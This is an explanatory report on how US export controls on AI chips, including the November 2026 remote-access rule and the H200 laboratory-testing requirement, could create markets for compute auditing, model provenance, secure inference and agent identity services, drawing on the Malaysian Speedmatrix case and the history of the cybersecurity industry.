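# Markets for AI compliance and assurance under export controls: compute auditing, model provenance, secure inference and agent identity

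## What are AI assurance services, and why would export controls create demand for them?

AI assurance services supply evidence about AI systems and the hardware they run on to people who cannot check the facts themselves, such as customers, lenders, insurers or government officials. The United States restricts where the most advanced AI chips may go and, since November 2026, who may use them remotely. Companies abroad that buy, house or rent out these chips therefore need to show US officials where the chips are and who uses them.

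Speedmatrix, a cloud company in the Malaysian state of Johor, is in that position. Its parent, Megaspeed International of Singapore, is a customer of the US chip designer Nvidia. In *Malaysia denies clearing Megaspeed, checks for illegal chip re-exports*, Tan (2026) reports that Speedmatrix imports its own servers and AI chips and installs them in rented data centers. US and Singaporean authorities are investigating whether Megaspeed diverted Nvidia chips to China, which Megaspeed denies. To clear its name, Speedmatrix would have to show that the chips are still in Malaysia and who has been using them.

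Establishing where the chips are and who uses them is not easy. In mid-November the Malaysian trade ministry and customs department were still trying to find out whether any of the chips had left the country, according to AsiaOne's *MITI says it never cleared Megaspeed, Speedmatrix* (2026). The ministry said its officials' visits to the company's data centers were routine monitoring and denied having cleared anyone. *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan, 2026) cites a New York Times report that Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips in Johor for Alibaba, the Chinese technology company. Malaysia's trade minister wanted to see shipping manifests before acting, saying "We cannot simply accuse" (AsiaOne, *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules*, 2026).

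The US government moved faster. Within a week the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces these controls, put Megaspeed, Speedmatrix and five related companies on its trade blacklist, the Entity List. According to Mustaffa's *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (2026), BIS cited a "significant risk" of diversion, which means moving a controlled chip to a place, user or use that its export authorization did not allow. Although a significant risk is well short of proof, Malaysia advised its data center operators not to host or serve the listed companies. By December 3 the operator DayOne had dropped Speedmatrix, according to Malaysiakini's *Data centre giant cuts ties with Megaspeed's M'sian unit amid Nvidia controversy* (2026).

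### Chips, models and agents

An AI chip is a processor that does huge numbers of multiplications and additions at the same time, which is almost all that running an AI model involves. A data center is a building full of servers that hold these chips, with the power, cooling and network links they need. One company may own the building and another the chips, as in Johor. In the industry, a "neocloud" is a company whose main business is renting out AI chips, which its customers use remotely over a network.

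The work is either training or inference. Training adjusts the numbers inside a model, called its weights, step by step until the model does its task well. The weights are the valuable part because anyone with a copy of them and enough chips can run the model. Inference is running the trained model, for example to answer a question or write a program.

An agent is a model that someone has connected to software tools and given a goal, so that it can take actions as well as answer questions. OpenClaw, an open-source agent that spread quickly in January 2026, managed its users' email, calendars and messages. Nguyen recounts in *Assuring Intelligence* that within days researchers found flaws that let outsiders hijack it. A bank or shop that receives a request from such an agent cannot tell from the request alone whose instructions the agent is following.

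Chips are the easiest of these things to track, and the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* gives several reasons. Developers of the most capable models need them, and the computing used to train such models has roughly doubled every six months for a decade, a total increase of about a millionfold. Large clusters of chips are hard to hide. Inspectors can count chips and measure their speed, and governments can withhold them, whereas data and algorithms are easy to copy. A single company, TSMC of Taiwan, makes about 90% of the most advanced chips. The board is much less hopeful about inspecting models themselves, since existing techniques cannot reliably verify a model's inner workings to another party.

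### Why a shipped chip drops out of sight

An export control is a law that forbids sending certain goods, software or technical knowledge abroad without the government's permission. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) handles US controls on dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. An exporter usually applies for a license and names the item, its destination, who will finally use it (the end user) and what for (the end use). US controls still apply after the first sale, so the buyer may also need a license to send the item to a third country or transfer it to another company in the same country.

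So BIS has legal authority over a chip in Johor long after it has left the factory, but limited means of knowing what happens to it. When BIS decides on a license, it has a description of what the buyer intends to do. Afterwards it depends on the owner's reports, what officials see on visits and what the host government passes on. An official who visits a data center can count the servers, but cannot tell from that count whether the same servers will be there a month later or who has logged in to them.

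Remote use makes this worse, because a chip in Johor can train a model for a customer in China without moving, while most goods must go through customs before a factory in China can use them. Washington has barred Chinese companies from buying advanced chips directly since 2022, and Mustaffa writes that they reportedly turned to leasing computing power in South-east Asia instead. BIS (2026) gave this kind of circumvention as the reason for its November rule. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule requires licenses for most advanced chips going to Malaysia and four other countries, and for chips in data centers that provide more than a set amount of computing to companies with Chinese headquarters or parents.

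Weights are even harder to track, because copying them leaves the original in place. In January 2025, BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* added a control on the weights of certain advanced models, but the November 2026 rule removed it. Services that prove where a model came from are therefore now less relevant to US export law than services that prove where a chip is.

### Who claims, who checks and who relies

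Assurance is evidence that a claim is true, checked by someone other than the party making the claim. *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (2024), from the British government's technology department (DSIT), defines it more loosely as tools and techniques to measure, evaluate and communicate how trustworthy an AI system is. This includes advice, training and a company's own internal testing. For export controls, the outside check is the important part, because a company under suspicion is unlikely to persuade anyone by vouching for itself.

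Financial auditing is the familiar model. A company publishes accounts, an audit firm examines them, a regulator or professional body decides which firms may do audits, and investors rely on the result. The same four roles apply to chips:

- The **claimant** is the party whose statement is in question. Speedmatrix would claim that its chips are in Johor and that it has named all its customers.
- The **checker** tests the claim. This could be an engineering firm, an accountancy or a government inspector.
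- The **accreditor** decides who is competent and independent enough to be a checker. Accreditation is approval of the checkers, and is separate from any verdict on the companies they examine.
- The **relying party** acts on the result. BIS would rely on it in granting a license, Nvidia in making a sale, DayOne in leasing out space.

One organization can hold two of these roles. BIS's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* created a way to approve data centers in advance as trusted recipients of chips, which made BIS both checker and relying party. A checker can also be too close to the claimant. Nguyen observes that the groups that test leading AI models get most of their money from a few like-minded philanthropists and from the laboratories whose models they test. Some roles may also be unfilled. DSIT surveyed the British market in 2024 and found many firms selling assurance but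 no fully active certification scheme.

The Malaysian visits show that a check is of little use when these roles are unclear. Officials went and looked, but the ministry did not say that it had tested any particular claim, so a landlord or lender had nothing to rely on.

Assurance means demonstrating to outsiders that a claim is true, whereas compliance means meeting a rule and security means preventing harm, such as the theft of chips or weights. A neocloud may comply fully but be unable to show it because it never kept records that an outsider would trust. It may also protect its servers well against thieves and still break the law by renting them to the wrong customer. Many companies seem aware that complying is different from demonstrating compliance. In the DSIT survey of 1,347 business leaders, only 44% felt comfortable demonstrating that their AI systems complied with existing British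 regulations. That survey concerned AI rules in general rather than export controls. Under export controls, the facts to prove are in some ways simpler, such as whether a chip is in Johor, but the company making the claim has stronger reasons to lie.

### Four services

Four kinds of service could supply the missing evidence. In compute auditing, an independent party checks where AI chips are, who uses them, how much and for what. Model provenance is a checkable record of who developed a model, any earlier model it builds on, what data it was trained on and how it was later changed. Secure inference means running a model so that the inputs, outputs or weights stay confidential, or so that the user can check which model answered. It usually depends on a trusted execution environment, a part of a processor that isolates a program from the machine's operator and can report what is running. Agent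 identity verification means checking which agent is acting, for whom and with what authority.

| Service | Claim it supports | Who would buy it | Who would rely on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute auditing | "Our chips are where we said, and these customers used this much computing." | Neoclouds, data center operators, chip exporters | BIS, host governments, chip makers, lenders |
| Model provenance | "We built this model from this base model and this data." | Model developers, companies that build products on models | Business customers, regulators, courts |
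| Secure inference | "This model produced the answer, and the operator could not read your data." | Cloud companies, model developers | Customers with confidential data, owners of weights |
| Agent identity verification | "This agent acts for this person and may spend this much." | Companies that deploy agents, websites that receive them | Banks, merchants, employers |

BIS clearly has a role only in the first row. In the other rows, the relying party is mostly a private customer who would want the evidence even without US export controls. The services still overlap in technique. A chip auditor needs access to records that the operator's customers consider secret, and the UN board warns that even basic facts about location or capacity can reveal strategically sensitive information. The board suggests confidential computing, the commercial name for the use of trusted execution environments,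 as one way to let a checker learn only the answer to an agreed question, but it doubts that current versions would be secure against every government.

### Where the demand might come from

Export controls could create demand for assurance services directly if BIS made independent evidence a condition of a license. Fear of losing business could also create demand. DayOne dropped Speedmatrix although no court had found against it, and a data center operator that saw this may well pay for assurance to avoid being dropped too. A property consultant in Johor told Mustaffa that projects with many Chinese customers, or with no clear way to comply with US rules, could have trouble raising money. If so, an audit that costs far less than a delayed loan would be easy to justify.

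So far, however, companies and officials in Malaysia have mostly reacted by excluding suspect customers, which requires much less evidence than verification. DayOne ended its relationship with Speedmatrix instead of commissioning an audit of Speedmatrix's chips. An operator that rents only to large American companies has no Chinese customers whose computing use it would need to prove. It would still have to know who its customers are, and Malaysia's trade minister expects more know-your-customer checks, which cover a customer's identity, owners and business before and during a sale. Even these checks can produce basic errors. BIS listed PT Megaspeed International under Malaysia, and the Malaysian ministry replied that the company was neither a Malaysian entity nor an operator or tenant of any data center there. Tan explains that it is an Indonesian subsidiary.

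It is also unclear whether the technology is ready. The experts the UN board consulted disagreed about building verification into hardware. Optimists said it would take two years and tens of millions of dollars, while pessimists thought it was impossible. They were considering checks between rival states, which is the hardest setting. A neocloud that wants its next shipment of chips has a reason to cooperate with the checker, so cheaper and cruder methods may be enough, at least for honest neoclouds.

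Some buyers may want assurance for reasons unrelated to export law. Nguyen wants large companies to require it in their contracts with AI vendors, and expects insurers, which already price cyber risk, to reward it. This is mainly a recommendation. DSIT's evidence on actual buyers in 2024 shows that most users of AI assurance wanted to protect their reputations, but that poor understanding of the risks held back demand.

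A need for evidence also doesn't guarantee that anyone can make money supplying it. A chip maker could include a location check with its chips at no extra charge to protect its sales, and a government could send its own inspectors. People who expect a large new industry usually point to cybersecurity, which developed after the internet and now sells protection to almost every company. Whether AI assurance grows in the same way depends on which of the four services companies will pay for because of export controls, which they would buy anyway, and which chip makers or governments will provide for free.

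## What do US export rules now require companies to prove?

US export rules require companies that sell or operate AI chips to know who ultimately owns their customers, how much computing those customers can use and, for some destinations, where the chips will end up. Companies mostly collect this information themselves and report it to BIS. The main exception is a January 2026 rule on selling Nvidia's H200 chip to China, which requires exporters to use an independent testing laboratory. This is the clearest case so far of an export rule creating an assurance service.

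### From chips to model weights and back

BIS first restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. A year later, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) revised the limits and measured chips by total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is how many trillion operations it can do per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100 does about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,824. Multiplying by bit length keeps a chip from scoring higher merely because it works with shorter, less precise numbers.

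The 2023 changes made a customer's ownership matter as well as its address. According to BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), exporters have since November 2023 needed a license to send advanced chips to any business whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, even if the business is somewhere else. The embargoed countries, which BIS calls Country Group D:5, include China and, for this purpose, Hong Kong, so the requirement covers a Singaporean subsidiary of a Beijing company.

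In January 2025, in its last days in office, the Biden administration extended the controls to the whole world with the AI Diffusion Rule. Jones Day's *New Export Control Rule Regulates Global Diffusion of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes limits on where chips could go, how many could go there and who could have them. The rule also controlled model weights, under a separate classification, 4E091. It made exceptions for small amounts of computing, and Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* explains that companies from the United States and certain allies could get a single approval to build data centers in most of the world. If BIS had enforced the whole rule, exporters would have had to show how much computing had gone to each country, and developers where copies of their weights were.

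On May 13, 2025, two days before the Diffusion Rule was to take effect, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule and tell its enforcement officials to ignore it, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*. The text was still in the regulations a year later, however, according to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year Review and 2026 Mid Year Update* (2026). The Diffusion Rule had moved the 2023 requirement about ownership into a different section of the regulations, so it was unclear whether that requirement still applied if BIS was not enforcing the rule. Holland & Knight (2026) reports that BIS received questions about this, and on May 31, 2026, BIS answered that the requirement did apply.

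The November 2026 rule rescinded the Diffusion Rule. According to Morrison Foerster, it removed 4E091 and several exceptions but kept the worldwide scope of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips. That rule applies US controls to foreign-made goods that depend on US technology, which gives BIS authority over chips made in Taiwan.

### The November 2026 rule on remote access

Since 2009, BIS had held that providing computing power over a network was not subject to the export regulations. Under that position, US export controls did not stop a data center abroad from letting Chinese customers use chips that nobody could ship to them without a license, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on November 19, 2026, narrows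 that position.

Under the new rule, a company needs a license to export, re-export or transfer an advanced chip if it knows the chip is going to a data center that provides "significant" computing to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in an embargoed country or Macau. The data center can be anywhere. In US export law, "knowledge" includes being aware of a high probability that something is true, and officials can infer it from a deliberate failure to find out.

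"Significant" means a total of more than 12,000,000 TPP across the chips at one data center or at several "linked" ones. Morrison Foerster describe linked data centers as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Counting them together prevents an operator from avoiding the limit by dividing a cluster between two buildings. An operator might need network diagrams to determine whether two sites are linked. Morrison Foerster suggest that operators with several sites consider keeping the computing that serves customers from embargoed countries separate from the computing that serves other customers.

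Access can also be indirect. A neocloud in Frankfurt that rents chips to a reseller in Dubai has to consider the reseller's customers too.

The duty continues after delivery. If a data center later starts providing significant computing to these customers, its owner, its operator or whoever makes the transfer has to get a license, whether or not they took part in the original sale. An auditor's certificate from the day the chips arrived would soon be out of date. Building the chips into a foreign-made server doesn't avoid the control, because it lacks the exemption that export rules often give to foreign goods containing only a little US content.

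An exemption covers "commercial recommender systems", such as the software an online shop uses to choose which products to show. A company would have trouble proving that it qualifies.

The company would have to show that its chips are ranking products and not training a language model, which is much harder for an outsider to verify than whose name is on the contract.

Data centers that already provided significant computing to these customers have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a license or "face future export restrictions". BIS will decide applications case by case, so an operator that applies before the deadline may still not have a license by then. Public comments close on January 19, and Morrison Foerster expects the threshold and the method of adding up TPP to be key issues. Operators therefore have to gather evidence for a limit that BIS could still change. They may also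 want records of past remote access, because the rule makes assertions about its legal status that Morrison Foerster calls contestable.

A separate part of the rule requires a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, regardless of who will use them, because BIS sees a higher risk of diversion there. Companies with a US headquarters or parent are exempt if the exporter files reports. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) describes these reports as monthly. So a French neocloud with no Chinese customers needs no license under either part for chips in Paris, but needs one for chips in Johor, Malaysia. For an American competitor in Johor, the exporter would only have to file the reports, unless the competitor also served Chinese customers above the threshold.

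BIS also threatens countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and new license requirements, which gives host governments their own reason to want evidence.

BIS says the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan's publication that this was a first in their experience. Operators who are unsure what the rule means will be asking BIS, which did not draft it.

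The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026 and sent it to the Senate. The bill would add remote access to the Export Control Reform Act, the statute behind BIS's rules, so that BIS could regulate the rental of computing directly. Under the November rule, BIS can still require a license only when a chip is exported, re-exported or transferred.

### How many chips is 12 million TPP?

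Each H100 has a TPP of 15,824, so an operator can provide 758 of them, with a total of 11,994,592, without crossing the 12,000,000 threshold. A 759th brings the total to 12,010,416, which requires a license. H100s usually come eight to a server, so the 95th server takes the operator over the threshold. It takes fewer of the newer chips to cross it. Nvidia's B200 has a TPP of about 36,000, so 334 are enough.

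The threshold is low by the standards of leading AI developers. xAI opened its Colossus cluster in 2024 with about 100,000 H100s, more than 130 times the threshold. A neocloud could exceed the threshold with one mid-sized customer.

TPP, however, measures speed rather than the amount of computing done. A Chinese company appears to exceed the threshold if it uses 759 H100s for an afternoon, but not if it uses 758 for a year. At 40% of their top speed, 758 H100s would do about 9.5 × 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP) in that year, close to the 10²⁵ at which the European Union's AI Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities. Staying below the threshold therefore slows a large training run more than it prevents one. Because the threshold is based on speed, the operator needs to know the largest number of chips that these customers could use at the same time, so a monthly bill is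 the wrong record to keep.

Suppose a neocloud in Frankfurt has 2,000 H100s at two linked sites and rents 650 of them, totaling 10,285,600 TPP, to two Chinese companies. BIS's explanation refers to computing for "an entity" in one place and for "companies" in another, so it is unclear whether the two customers should be added together, but a cautious operator would add them. A company in Shanghai then buys a Singaporean startup that rents another 150 of the neocloud's chips. The total rises to 800 chips, or 12,659,200 TPP, and the neocloud appears to need a license even though no chip has moved and nobody has signed a new rental contract.

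To show that it was below the threshold before the sale, and to notice when it went above it, the neocloud would need:

- a list of every chip at both sites, with its model, serial number and TPP
- a description of the network links between its sites, and to anyone else's
- the ultimate parent of every customer, including the customers of resellers, and the date of the last check
- logs of how many chips each customer could use at any moment, including chips it had reserved but left idle

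The neocloud can easily provide contracts for the 650 chips, but they don't rule out that a Chinese company is using some of the other 1,350 through a reseller or a front company. To prove that Chinese use is small, the neocloud therefore needs records for those chips too. It also writes the logs itself, so a skeptical chip supplier has good reason to want someone else to check them.

### The rule that requires a laboratory

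Until January 2026, BIS presumed that it would refuse licenses to sell chips like the H200 to China. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced that presumption with case-by-case review for chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X qualify. Among other conditions, a third-party laboratory must review every shipment before it leaves the United States.

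The laboratory confirms that the chips are no more powerful than the exporter's application states. It checks their TPP, memory bandwidth and capacity, and the speed of their connections to other chips. It can test a representative sample, as long as it chooses the sample itself. It then issues a certificate, which the exporter submits to BIS. The testing should make it hard to ship a faster chip under the name of a permitted one.

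BIS requires the laboratory to have its headquarters in the United States and do the testing there, and no company from an embargoed country or Macau may control it. The laboratory may not own a stake in any party to the sale or gain anything from the export except its fee. BIS can disqualify a laboratory at any time and for any reason, and the exporter then loses case-by-case review until it finds another. Case-by-case review applies only to exports from the United States, so an H200 made in Taiwan has to pass through the United States on its way to China.

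This is assurance in the full sense, with a claimant, an independent checker and an official who relies on the result. But it covers only what the chip can do. The laboratory cannot show where the chip goes next, which is the subject of the proposed Chip Security Act, or who uses it. On those questions BIS relies on the exporter, which has to:

- show that the total TPP of the product sent to China and Macau is at most half of what US customers have received
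- confirm that no military user will have the chips or remote access to them
- list the intended remote users who are in, or have a parent in, Belarus, China, Cuba, Iran, Macau, North Korea, Russia or Venezuela
- describe the buyer's physical security and its know-your-customer procedures
- verify that any cloud company using the chips will not transfer weights trained on them to an end user that the license application did not disclose, unless BIS agrees

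BIS promises to check the relevant certifications routinely by "any methods it deems appropriate", but does not require the exporter to hire anyone to check them first. The condition on weights is the most interesting one for assurance because testing it would require someone to establish which chips trained a given model and who has received copies. This condition on a chip sale makes model provenance relevant even without a classification like 4E091.

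The testing business looks small. BIS expected the rule to bring in 100 more license applications a year and add 28.3 hours of paperwork in total, or about 17 minutes per application. That estimate almost certainly excludes the laboratories' own work. Even so, 100 applications a year from a handful of exporters will not support many laboratories.

### Approved data centers and chip factories

A data center that BIS has approved in advance, called a "validated end user", can receive chips without a separate license for each shipment. In exchange, it must keep an inventory, report to BIS and let US officials inspect the site. For an operator that expects many shipments, avoiding separate licenses could be worth the expense of keeping good records.

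Some of the conditions applied to AI models as well as chips. A copy of the regulations on CustomsMobile, a website that tracks customs law, shows how they stood in August 2026. Validated data centers could store the weights of models classified under 4E091 only in certain places. They could fine-tune such a model (train it further for a particular purpose) only if this took no more than 25% of the operations used to train the original. To check that limit, an inspector would have needed to know how much computing both the fine-tuning and the original training took, and the original developer might well have kept the latter figure secret. The November rule has since removed the classification that both conditions refer to.

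Chip factories, by contrast, have to prove that a chip is not an AI chip. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) set out procedures for foundries and the companies that package chips. Unless BIS has approved or authorized the chip's designer, the factory must presume that an advanced logic chip is controlled and meant for data centers, and it needs evidence to overcome that presumption. Morrison Foerster report that the November rule leaves fewer ways to do so, depending on where the designer or its parent is based. A Malaysian company that designs some other kind of advanced chip may therefore have to provide more evidence than before.

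### Export controls on a finished model

The Commerce Department has also used export controls against finished models. On June 12, 2026, it forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which Anthropic restored on July 1. A June executive order had called for a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement, but Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) concludes that the government now has a licensing system in practice.

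A private assurance firm would find it hard to help a developer in Anthropic's position without knowing what the government tests for. With chips, a company knows that the number is 12,000,000, but in early November the administration was refusing to release information about its AI testing framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (November 2026).

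### Who accepts the proof

A data center that stays below the remote access threshold does not need a license under that part of the rule, so it has no license application in which to present its evidence to BIS. Private parties are the most likely to ask for that evidence. A chip supplier needs to know whether its sale requires a license, and a landlord or lender wants to know whether its tenant or borrower could end up like Speedmatrix. Any of them could accept an independent audit or decide that the operator's signed statement is enough.

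| Rule | Fact to prove | Who accepts the proof now |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership requirement, since November 2023 | The buyer has no headquarters or ultimate parent in an embargoed country or Macau | The seller, which is answerable to BIS |
| Remote access, November 2026 | Customers from those places can use no more than 12,000,000 TPP | Chip suppliers, landlords and lenders; BIS if it investigates |
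| Exemption for recommender systems, November 2026 | The chips run a commercial recommender system | Chip suppliers; BIS if it investigates |
| Five added countries, November 2026 | Where the chips are going and who will use them, or that the recipient has a US headquarters or parent | BIS, through licenses or monthly reports |
| H200 sales to China, January 2026: performance | The chips are no more powerful than the application states | An independent US laboratory, then BIS |
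| H200 sales to China, January 2026: use | Who the remote users are, how secure the site is and where trained weights may go | BIS, on the exporter's certification |
| Foundry checks, January 2025, tightened November 2026 | An advanced chip is not a controlled data center chip | The foundry or packaging company, which is answerable to BIS |
| Validated data centers, since October 2024 | Which chips are on site, and that the operator keeps to its conditions | BIS, through reports and inspections |

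## How did cybersecurity become an industry after the internet?

Cybersecurity became an industry in stages, as companies gained new reasons to pay for it. They bought antivirus software and firewalls because attacks were taking up their time and losing them money, and website certificates because they wanted to sell online. From about 2003, laws, card companies and large customers also held them responsible for other people's data and increasingly required them to prove that they protected it, which created work for auditors and accredited assessors. The research firm Gartner expects worldwide information security spending to reach $247.5 billion in 2026, according to Software Strategies Blog's *Only 16% govern third-party AI*. Most of that appears to go to protection, and much less to audits and other proof of it.

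US export controls also shaped this industry in the 1990s, when they restricted encryption. In that case the law held a security market back.

### Worms, viruses and the first firewalls

In November 1988 a graduate student, Robert Morris, released a worm, a program that copied itself from computer to computer across the internet. *Computer Security* (1989), a report by Congress's audit agency, GAO, says the worm infected up to 6,000 machines within hours, about one in ten of the little more than 60,000 then on the network. University experts removed it from most sites within two days. It wasted a lot of staff time but did no permanent damage. The Defense Department responded by funding an emergency team at Carnegie Mellon University. Because the team was a public service, it left little for companies to sell.

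Private spending grew as ordinary businesses began to suffer losses. Viruses spread between personal computers on floppy disks, and later by email. The ILOVEYOU virus of 2000 sent itself to everyone in the victim's address book, as GAO's *Information Security* describes. Antivirus software of that period mainly compared files with a list of known viruses. Each new virus made the list out of date, so companies such as McAfee could charge for updates year after year.

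A firewall controls which traffic may pass between a company's network and the internet. Companies and universities first built their own out of routers and other equipment, according to Computerworld. According to Dark Reading's *Who Invented the Firewall?*, the first commercial firewall was SEAL, which Digital Equipment Corporation shipped in 1992. Its designer, Marcus Ranum, thought it was notable because it came with a manual, a part number and the backing of a large company. Check Point, an Israeli company, introduced its own firewall in 1994. By February 1996 it had 40% of the world market, and that June it raised $67 million by selling shares to the public, according to the encyclopedia entry *Check Point Software Technologies*.

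These customers bought to protect themselves. No law required them to, and hardly anyone outside a company needed to know whether it had a firewall.

### Certificates for online shops

Online shopping changed that, because a shopper about to type in a card number needs to know that the website belongs to the shop. In the mid-1990s Netscape, which made the leading web browser, introduced a system that encrypts the connection and checks the site's certificate, a signed statement that a particular cryptographic key belongs to that site. A company called a certificate authority checks the claim and signs the certificate, and the browser accepts only certificates from authorities that its maker has approved.

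This arrangement filled all four roles in assurance. The shop made the claim, the certificate authority checked it, the browser maker acted as accreditor, and the shopper relied on the result. The shop paid because a browser warning would have driven customers away. VeriSign, founded in 1995, became the largest seller, and Symantec bought its certificate business in 2010 for about $1.28 billion.

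Websites need certificates more than ever, but most no longer have to pay for them. Let's Encrypt, a nonprofit backed by browser makers and other technology companies, began issuing them free in 2015 and became the largest issuer. Software can check that an applicant controls a web address, so each extra certificate costs almost nothing to issue. Commercial authorities still sell certificates that require more checking, such as confirming a company's legal identity.

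### How export controls held back encryption

While Netscape was building encryption into its browser, the US government was trying to keep strong encryption from spreading abroad. Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. A key is a string of bits, and each extra bit doubles the number of keys an attacker may have to try. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, and a 56-bit key has 65,536 times as many.

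US law classed most encryption as a munition, so exporters needed a license from the State Department for each sale and had to name the final customer. Software companies often sold through resellers and didn't know who the final customer was (Diffie and Landau, 2005, *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st*). In 1992 the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, agreed to faster approval for mass-market software with keys of at most 40 bits. To qualify, a seller encrypted test data with a key from the State Department and sent back the result. The government ran this check itself, so the check created no business for private laboratories.

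The National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), which Congress had requested, found no analytical basis for the 40-bit figure. By then outsiders had shown how weak 40-bit encryption was. In 1995 a French researcher, Damien Doligez, used about 120 workstations and a few larger computers to break a 40-bit message in eight days. A student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology did the same in January 1996 with one $83,000 computer.

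Americans could legally use any encryption at home, but export law still weakened what they got. Netscape let people download a 40-bit version of its browser and sold a stronger version in a box. Many more Americans used the weak version because downloading was more convenient. Microsoft shipped Windows NT 4 worldwide with a 40-bit module, which US customers could replace with some effort. Large software companies made about half their sales abroad and did not want to support two versions of their products. Small companies had no export lawyers, and the National Research Council thought they were the most likely to leave encryption out altogether.

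Foreign companies took some of the business. Brokat, a German firm, offered banks stronger encryption than they could get in Netscape or Microsoft browsers, and won half of the European internet banking market. Encryption made up 10% or less of its revenue, so the US companies had also lost sales of banking software. *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues, 1999) reports the case and counts 805 encryption products from 35 foreign countries, 149 more than in December 1997. A lobby group that opposed the controls helped pay for the survey, and a count of products is weak evidence of sales. US companies also found ways around the rules. According to Computerwoche, RSA, a leading encryption company, acquired a Japanese firm to form a subsidiary outside US controls, and Sun Microsystems arranged to sell a 128-bit product from Moscow.

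Nobody knew how much the controls cost. Industry estimates ranged from $160 million in known losses in 1993 to $6 billion to $9 billion in revenue at risk. The National Research Council could not determine the size of the affected market to within a factor of 100. It also noted that few people used encryption even inside the United States, so lack of interest may have held the market back as much as the law did. Diffie and Landau blamed the law more, although both worked for Sun, which wanted to export. The controls clearly made products weaker, but their effect on total security spending is much less certain, and firewalls sold well in the same years.

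The government also tried to use export law to create a new service. Under rules it announced in October 1996, companies could export encryption of any strength if it included "key recovery", meaning that a third party kept a spare key which the police could obtain. The government had to approve the key holder in advance. Companies could export 56-bit products without this feature only if they promised to develop it within two years. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls*, businesses and privacy groups objected to the government's role in deciding who could hold and use the keys. The Service's *Encryption Technology* explains that many businesses wanted a spare key in case they lost their own, but they wanted the market to supply it. Foreign competitors told customers that all American encryption had a back door. In 1998 the administration stopped requiring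 both the promise and the advance approval.

This seems a closer precedent for compute auditing than the 40-bit limit. Key holders, like chip auditors, would have been private third parties giving the government access to information it could not otherwise see. Customers had little reason to pay for a service that mainly benefited the police, and customers abroad could buy elsewhere.

Regulation of commercial encryption exports moved in 1996 to the Commerce Department bureau that later became BIS. On January 14, 2000, the bureau issued rules that let companies export retail encryption of any key length after a single technical review, except to seven countries that the United States accused of supporting terrorism. Diffie and Landau give several reasons for the change: online commerce needed encryption, programmers around the world were sharing source code that no exporter controlled, Congress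 was close to passing its own bill, and the military wanted to buy commercial software with good security built in.

### Mandates and the assessors they created

After 2000, governments and business partners increasingly told companies to spend on security. California's breach-notification law, which took effect in July 2003, required businesses to tell Californians when an intruder had obtained their unencrypted personal data. Before that, a company could keep quiet about a theft, and the people whose data was stolen bore most of the harm. In 2005 the data broker ChoicePoint had to admit that it had sold personal records to criminals posing as legitimate customers, and it later paid $15 million to settle federal charges. Every other state had a similar law by 2018. The California law required no audit, but it gave companies a reason to buy encryption because they did not have to report the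 loss of encrypted data.

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which followed the accounting fraud at Enron, requires managers of public companies to assess their controls over financial reporting. At larger companies, an outside auditor must give an opinion on those controls. Companies keep their accounts on computers, so the auditor also wants to know who can log in and change the figures.

Four other schemes deal with security more directly:

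| Scheme | Who asks for it | Who checks | Who approves the checkers |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCI DSS, 2004 | Card networks, through merchants' banks | Approved assessors; smaller merchants assess themselves | A council set up by the card networks |
| SOC 2, about 2011 | Business customers | Accounting firms | State licensing boards |
| FedRAMP, 2011 | US federal agencies | Accredited assessment firms | An accreditation body and the FedRAMP office |
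| CMMC, in contracts from 2025 | The US defense department | Authorized assessment firms; self-assessment for less sensitive work | An accreditation body under contract to the department |

PCI DSS is a security standard for anyone who handles payment cards. Contracts require it, and a shop can hardly refuse, because its bank can fine it or stop processing its card payments. A merchant with more than six million Visa transactions a year needs a full yearly assessment, while a small shop usually fills in a questionnaire.

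A SOC 2 report is an accountant's opinion on how a service company protects its customers' data. A Type 1 report covers the design of the company's controls on one date. For a Type 2 report, the accountant also tests whether the controls worked over a period, often six months or a year. A Type 2 report would suit the November 2026 chip rule better, because the duty under that rule continues after delivery. No general law requires SOC 2, but large customers ask for it before signing a contract, and a supplier can give the same report to all of them.

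FedRAMP applies a similar idea to the government's own purchases. A cloud company pays an accredited firm to assess its service, and multiple agencies can then use the same results.

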